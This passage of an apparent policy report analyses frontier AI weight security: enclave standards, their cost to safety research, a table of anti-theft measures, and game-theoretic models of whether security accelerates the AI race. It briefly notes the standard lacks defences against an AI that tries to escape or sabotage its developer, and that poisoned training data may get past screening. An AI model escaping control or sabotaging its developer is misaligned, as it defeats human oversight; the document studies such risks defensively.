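Each enclave has to fit in one building and can't connect directly to another. Staff must carry encrypted disks to move large amounts of data between them. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that these limits might rule out training a model across several data centres, or force developers to find very different ways to do it. That could be a huge problem for a company whose next model needs more chips than one site can hold.

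The design is not specific to one model, so later models can move into the same buildings. However, it relies on weights staying much larger than the outputs that have to leave the enclave. If that changes, the standard calls for different controls. To keep the outputs small, a developer could process results inside the enclave and remove the model's long reasoning before sending out an answer.

This first version covers only long-term preparation. It leaves out most of the ordinary controls that a secure organisation also needs, and it does not yet say how low the data limits should be. It has no measures designed specifically for an AI that tries to escape or sabotage its developer, although many of the defences against spies would help. The isolated network does not serve outside customers, so a company that wanted to sell access to the same model would need a separate solution.

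Two gaps are more worrying because more time may not fix them. The company certifies its own buildings, and Thiergart and colleagues don't know how much assurance that gives compared with government inspection. They also require all incoming data to be screened for hidden attacks on AI systems, but admit that the best available methods can't reliably stop a sophisticated attacker. A developer could meet every requirement and still let in poisoned training data. Senior security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to the draft, which suggests that it is based on how such companies work, but neither company has committed to following it.

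### What strict security costs research

Braun thought that many people in AI badly underestimated how much this kind of security would slow them down. He expected slow approvals and limited access to hold back safety research most, but a false alarm might also lock researchers out of their work. They would hear about fewer results from other teams and have fewer colleagues to discuss ideas with. He also expected morale to suffer in companies that had moved fast because people shared a mission and talked freely.

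Researchers might also be unable to use the newest models as assistants. In 2025 Braun expected this drawback to grow as the models became as good as human researchers. Safety research could fall further behind if security forced safety teams to work with older models while the teams improving AI used the best ones inside the protected area.

Braun gave an example of how strict rules can reduce security at first. Researchers use many public software packages, some of them maintained by individuals in their spare time. RAND's list for SL5 would limit the company to software it writes itself or gets from extremely reliable suppliers. But replacements written inside the company have far fewer users to find their flaws. Braun expected AI to help a lot with finding these flaws, but thought the disadvantage would last at least a couple of years.

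He still wanted companies to accept these drawbacks, because he thought a model capable of extreme harm needed this protection. But it matters a great deal how much protection they get in return. Suppose that in the worked example strict security cuts the leader's research speed by a quarter. The leader then finishes its final model in month 10.7 instead of month 8, and the rival has to wait until month 5.3 to steal the next model. If the security raises the next model's chance of staying safe from 20% to 30%, while the chance for today's model stays at 20%, the leader's expected lead is about 20 months with or without it. If the next model's chance rises to 60%, the expected lead grows to almost 26 months. A measure that slows research this much therefore has to improve security a lot to be worthwhile, even before counting the lost safety research.

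Developers can limit the burden of security by applying the strictest rules only to the few systems that hold the weights, as in the draft standard, and letting people work more freely elsewhere. Interfaces that give safety researchers most of what they need would also help. If a company waits until a crisis to build these interfaces, it may have to choose between leaving the model exposed and stopping much of its safety work.

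### Delaying one theft or preventing several

Upload limits and output checks only delay theft unless somebody notices the transfer and stops it, so they are much more useful to a developer with a good response team. The table sorts the measures by what they do without such a team.

| Measure | What carries over to the next model | What could make it fail | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mainly delay one theft** | | | |
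| Upload limits | The equipment, but not the setting | Better compression, more output, more copies of the weights | Less room for outgoing data |
| Checking answers for hidden data | The method and the checking computers, after recalibration | An intruder who controls the checks or uses another route | Extra computing and many false alarms |
| Training weights to resist compression | Only the method | Slightly better compression | Repeated training for very little delay |
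| Rearranging the weights | The software | A better way to reassemble the pieces | Probably low |
| **Can lower the chance of theft across generations** | | | |
| Encrypted processing | The chips and the system for managing keys | A design flaw or a physical attack | Years of development and an unknown slowdown |
| Secure weight modules | The devices, if the next model fits | A flaw, or a change in model size or design | New hardware that nobody has yet proved at full scale |
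| Fewer people with direct access | The interfaces and working habits | Growing numbers of exceptions | Slower and narrower research |
| Insider-threat programmes | The trained staff and their records | Rapid hiring, coercion or legal limits | Loss of privacy and trust |
| Isolated networks and enclaves | The buildings and networks | Models that outgrow one site, or outputs as large as the weights | Major construction and much slower work |
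| Forensic watermarks | What the developer learns about how the theft happened | Removal, or a thief who never shows the copy | Very low |

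## Could better weight security speed up the race to build advanced AI?

In every calculation so far, a longer lead counts as a gain. But a lead that nobody can steal is also worth more, so developers might rush harder to win it. Good security also hides each side's progress from the other, which could frighten both into going faster. If these effects were strong enough, protecting weights could do harm even when the protection worked.

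### If the loser can copy the winner

In *Hot Take*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Peter Jordan compares two extremes to argue that security makes winning the race more valuable. If anyone could easily steal any model, nobody would gain money or power by training one, so only a philanthropist would pay for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people in all areas. If theft were impossible, the first company or country to reach AGI could dominate everyone else, so companies and countries would all have a strong reason to invest and race. Security also makes losing worse, because the loser can't catch up by stealing.

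Suppose that having the only such model is worth 100 to a country, sharing it with a rival is worth 50, and having none is worth 0. If the loser of the race steals the model immediately with probability *q*, the winner's expected value is 100 − 50*q* and the loser's is 50*q*. Coming first is worth 100(1 − *q*) more than coming second. This difference is 20 when *q* is 80%, and 60 if better security lowers *q* to 40%.

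In this calculation, *q* reflects how secure competitors expect the model that decides the race to be. If everyone expects that model to be secure, leaving today's weights exposed does little to reduce the value of winning.

Jordan noticed that the argument seems to imply investors should have stayed away, because he thought governments could almost certainly steal from the leading companies already. Yet OpenAI's latest funding round had raised $40 billion, with AGI as the explicit goal.

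Theft probably takes away little of what investors are paying for, because a foreign intelligence service that copies a model doesn't get the developer's customers. Legal imitation hasn't stopped the spending either. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) describes how Kimi K3 approached the best American performance at a fraction of the cost, and American developers have released stronger models since. Investors may also underestimate the risk of theft, or expect security to improve before it matters. If any of these explanations is right, somewhat better security would add little to investment in AI. The argument that better security speeds up the race is stronger for governments, which care more about whether a rival has the same model.

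### How much the prize matters

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) comes closest to modelling this formally. In its model, three equal developers each choose how much of their computing power to use for making AI more capable. The model covers a "takeoff period", which runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Going faster gives a developer a better chance of winning a commercial prize but leaves less time for safety research, and a catastrophe at one developer ruins them all.

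In equilibrium, a racing developer accepts another month of delay only if the month lowers cumulative hazard, the danger added up over the whole period, by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Here N is the number of developers, r is the monthly discount rate, π is the prize's share of everything at stake, and κ measures how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning. Gan uses N = 3, r = 0.25%, π = 0.5 and κ = 0.075, which gives a threshold of about 8.3 percentage points. If one rule set the pace for all three developers, the threshold would be r, or 0.25 percentage points, because nobody could get ahead and the group would count all of the danger, whereas each developer acting alone counts a third of it.

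Copying makes a head start less valuable, which corresponds to a lower κ. Halving κ lengthens the takeoff period from 18 months to 29 and cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 49%. If all developers published all their capability findings at once, they would slow to the pace of the common rule, under which takeoff takes 69 months and the chance of catastrophe is 6%.

These figures show the direction of the effect better than its size. The 75% comes from an AI Futures Project scenario, and Gan chose κ so that developers race as fast as they do in that scenario. If the danger at full speed is 25%, removing the prize closes 69% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, compared with over 90% in the main case.

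Theft also differs from publication because a thief gets a finished model after some delay and gives nothing in return. Gan notes that even delayed publication would partly restore the race. Gan's analysis leaves out foreign rivals, who are the most likely thieves.

### An early theft followed by a lockdown

In the forum debate that supplied the worked example, one participant was sceptical that securing weights would help. They thought developers would be much less tempted to sprint towards AGI if opponents could catch up almost immediately by stealing the weights. They also expected no lasting protection against states, because thousands of people would probably need access to the weights of a model in use, and keeping such widely accessed weights from a state would be an unprecedented achievement in computer security. Still, they said they didn't know whether better security would make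 the race better or worse.

Another participant replied that the timing of extreme security matters most. Suppose a company with weak security builds a model that makes AI research ten times faster. It has commercial reasons to do so, and the risk of theft hardly discourages it. China steals the model at once, and the US government soon locks the company down. This protects later models from theft, but China's research has sped up so much that the United States has to rush towards AI far smarter than people to stay ahead. Earlier security would have given the United States a larger lead and a better negotiating position.

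This sequence fits Greenblatt's forecast of weak security for early models and good security for the last ones. It may also create worse incentives than either extreme, because the theft gives the leader a stronger competitor and the later security then makes winning the race valuable again.

Gan's results can illustrate this. Suppose two developers are at the frontier and a theft brings a third up to their level. Gan didn't model theft, so the first two columns match only approximately.

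| Situation | Closest case in Gan's model | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody steals anything | Two developers | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Theft continues, so a head start is worth half as much | Three developers, κ halved | 29.4 months | 49% |
| One early theft, then a lockdown | Three developers, κ unchanged | 18 months | 75% |
| One early theft, then a lockdown that makes a head start worth twice as much | Three developers, κ doubled | 14.6 months | 81% |

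The difference between the first two rows is much too small to be meaningful. The last two are clearly worse, though the table overstates how much worse because it assumes the thief has as much computing power as its victims. In the worked example, the rival has only a fifth of the leader's chips, but the time a cautious leader can count on still falls from 17 months to 5. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) draws the same lesson from the *AI 2027* scenario, in which the theft of Agent-2 sets off a rush to copy and scale it up and removes any safety margin.

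The participants also discussed whether a developer that had made no preparations would have to stop work to install strong security, which would slow the race. The defender of security doubted this, especially if progress was fast, and also thought such a pause would come too early, since it is better to pause once transformative AI exists.

Anthropic made a small pause of this kind in November 2026, when it put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, partly to protect the weights better. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei said that American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is about an eighth to a quarter of that lead.

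A developer that left its weights exposed to calm the race would be betting that later models will also be easy to steal, and that its competitors know this. Developers are visibly working to prevent such theft, and Brundage is among those who think they can protect the most important weights. This is a poor bet when the chance of theft after 2027 is somewhere between 20% and 80%. If it fails, early models are stolen and later ones are locked down.

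### Fear of what the rival has

The sceptic also argued that uncertainty about a rival's progress can drive a race. Suppose two countries are equally advanced, but each sees a 30% chance that the other is far ahead. If falling behind would be terrible, each will invest more just in case. Each then sees the other investing more and responds by increasing its own investment again. The sceptic compared this to nuclear weapons, where counting the other side's warheads can prevent an arms race that neither side wants. The sceptic thought the best stable outcome was probably for major nations to have access to each other's models.

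In July 2026, Anthropic warned that the most dangerous model may be one that China trains in secret only for its military.

But others in the debate pointed out serious weaknesses in the nuclear comparison. You can count a rival's warheads without gaining any, but stealing its model gives you the model. AI can also speed up AI research, while warheads hardly help to build more warheads. And once a country has several thousand warheads, more add very little, whereas a country that holds back with a powerful model may lose everything to one that doesn't. The sceptic agreed that making more of the world's computing power available for research with the best model was very scary. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) adds that most scholars don't regard AI competition as a whole as an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology.

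Theft is also a poor way to get reassurance, because a thief can't tell whether the developer has a stronger model on another network. If security then improves, the thief won't be able to learn how good the next model is from the one it stole.

Economic theory gives the reassurance argument some support. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two companies that are in danger whenever the best model gets ahead of safety research. If each can see the other's progress, the threat of a renewed race can keep both at a safe pace. If new models stay hidden for a while, a company can cheat and build a lead before its rival reacts. For example, if safety advances at half the top speed of development, a company that races secretly for six months gains a lead equal to three months of full-speed work.

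How much secrecy matters depends on the danger. When the danger is low, the companies race even if they can see everything. When it is high enough, they can hold back even if hidden models take a long time to discover. In between, they keep to the safe pace only if hidden models are discovered soon enough.

Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026) examines companies that can quit the race for good. If news that a rival has stopped travels too slowly, both may race until disaster. Faster news can also backfire when trust is moderate, because each company is tempted to wait for the other to stop first. When trust is low, they race to disaster however fast the news travels. Clark concludes in *Import AI 468* (2026) that any slowdown would need reliable ways to check what companies are doing, as in nuclear arms control.

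Other work suggests that a race can be safer when competitors know less about each other. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes an older model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman in which each competitor decides once how much safety to give up for speed. In that model, competitors who know each other's abilities take more risks on average, because those in a close race know that it is close. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites a related finding that a moratorium is stable in more cases when countries are unsure who is ahead.

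The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. In the older model, competitors can't reward a rival's caution because they have all already made their choices. Information helps when competitors can see each other's caution and respond to it.

What countries learn about their rivals also matters. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that players in a simplified game chose unsafe development more often when they were behind or when their rivals had been unsafe. This finding comes from exploratory analysis, but it is a reason to doubt that a country would relax if it discovered that its rival really was ahead.

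Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that if superintelligence promised a decisive military advantage, a country about to lose the race might attack the leader's data centres. It would have less reason to attack if it still thought it could win. On this view, security that ends espionage could increase the danger of war, because espionage helps keep the race close. But weight security wouldn't stop all espionage. *Against racing to AGI* points out that operations less ambitious than stealing weights could still erase much of the leader's lead.

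### Could verified access replace theft?

Someone in the forum debate suggested giving all sides limited access to a model through an interface while keeping its weights secure. The sceptic agreed that this would provide much of the reassurance if a rival could confirm that the interface gave access to the developer's strongest model and that nobody had deliberately weakened it. But the sceptic suspected that proving this without leaking information would be very hard. The defender of security thought that considerable effort could make verification good enough, and that spies might provide it anyway.

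Part of the problem looks solvable, because the method that Rinberg and colleagues propose for catching hidden data could also let a trusted computer confirm that answers come from a particular set of weights. But it couldn't show that the developer has no better model. To check that, inspectors would have to know what the developer's large computing clusters are doing, and an inspector who knows that much can also help a thief or an attacker. Katzke and Futerman discuss this trade-off between transparency and security but are still optimistic about verification, because they expect a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI.

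Access through an interface also allows distillation, so verification would need to rely on a limited set of tests rather than unlimited questions.

The closest thing to verified access today is a plan for companies within one country. Amodei wants outside evaluators to have permanent, employee-like access to each leading developer, to check that it follows its own safety practices. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that OpenAI has agreed to let such evaluators in. These evaluators could reassure American companies about each other, but the Chinese government has little reason to trust them. On September 29, 2026, six American AI and chip companies signed a White House accord on safety controls and audits. The accord doesn't limit their pace, so Gan expects it not to change the race.

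Verified access would not reduce the prize for winning the race, so it answers only the argument about fear. Its great advantage over theft is that nobody else gets the weights. Jordan admits that he ignored the risk of misuse, and that this risk makes the case for security much stronger. The sceptic thought small-scale thieves would lack the computing power to do much harm, and considered biological attacks a far smaller risk than AI takeover. Another participant answered that a thief needs very little computing power to get instructions for a weapon from a model, and no longer needs the model afterwards.

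*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) gives some further reason to doubt that equal access is best. In its simulations, public release led to a race in which everyone had to keep improving to avoid falling behind, while a temporary gap in capability made people better off. This is weak evidence because a panel of language models supplied the key inputs.

### Would the leader use its lead for safety?

A longer lead reduces the danger only if the leader uses some of it to be careful. In Gan's model, a shared rule that delays the end of the takeoff period by up to a year cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 47%. A developer that slows down alone reduces the chance much less, because its rivals slow down only partly.

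Fudenberg and Koh find that a leader may choose to race even when its lead is large enough to let it wait. In their model, a leader far beyond what safety research can handle keeps racing because waiting would take too long. A leader closer to the safe level may pause and let its rival catch up if it expects the rival to be careful afterwards. In one of their examples, the rival never slows down, and a leader that paces itself until the rival catches up earns about 1.5% less than one that races throughout. Protecting a lead therefore makes caution possible, but whether the leader is cautious can depend on how it expects its rival to behave.

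In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei called for slower progress in capabilities so that safety work can keep up. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that even "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He also wants stronger protection against model theft, so that a slowdown doesn't let China overtake. Anthropic's six-week delay is some evidence that he would slow down, though it is short and part of the time goes to security itself.

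Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes Dario Amodei's claim that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's own race towards superintelligence pushes others to race too. These claims can both be true, and better security wouldn't change either of them.

Governments have given less reason for confidence. Alberto reports that President Trump rejected the slowdown in September, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper Global Times called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. A government that thinks this way may well use a secure lead to gain power. Katzke and Futerman warn of the same danger at home, because whoever controlled a superintelligence could escape democratic checks.

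The worked example's author thought the outcome would depend on secrecy. If the public learned about a powerful new model almost at once, the author expected enormous pressure on the leader to spend the time on safety and share the benefits. If nobody outside knew about the model, the author feared the leader would try to seize power. A developer can secure the weights without hiding what the model can do, but *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts that a race would make countries more secretive anyway.

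Rivals would also need a reason to believe a leader that promised restraint. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) uses game theory to study how a state close to a decisive advantage could show that it won't use that advantage against others. For example, the state could arrange things so that breaking its promise would do it serious harm, or it could accept large losses in advance that only a restrained state would accept. Either signal works only if the rival can check it, so a leader that secures its weights would have to open other parts of its AI programme to inspection.
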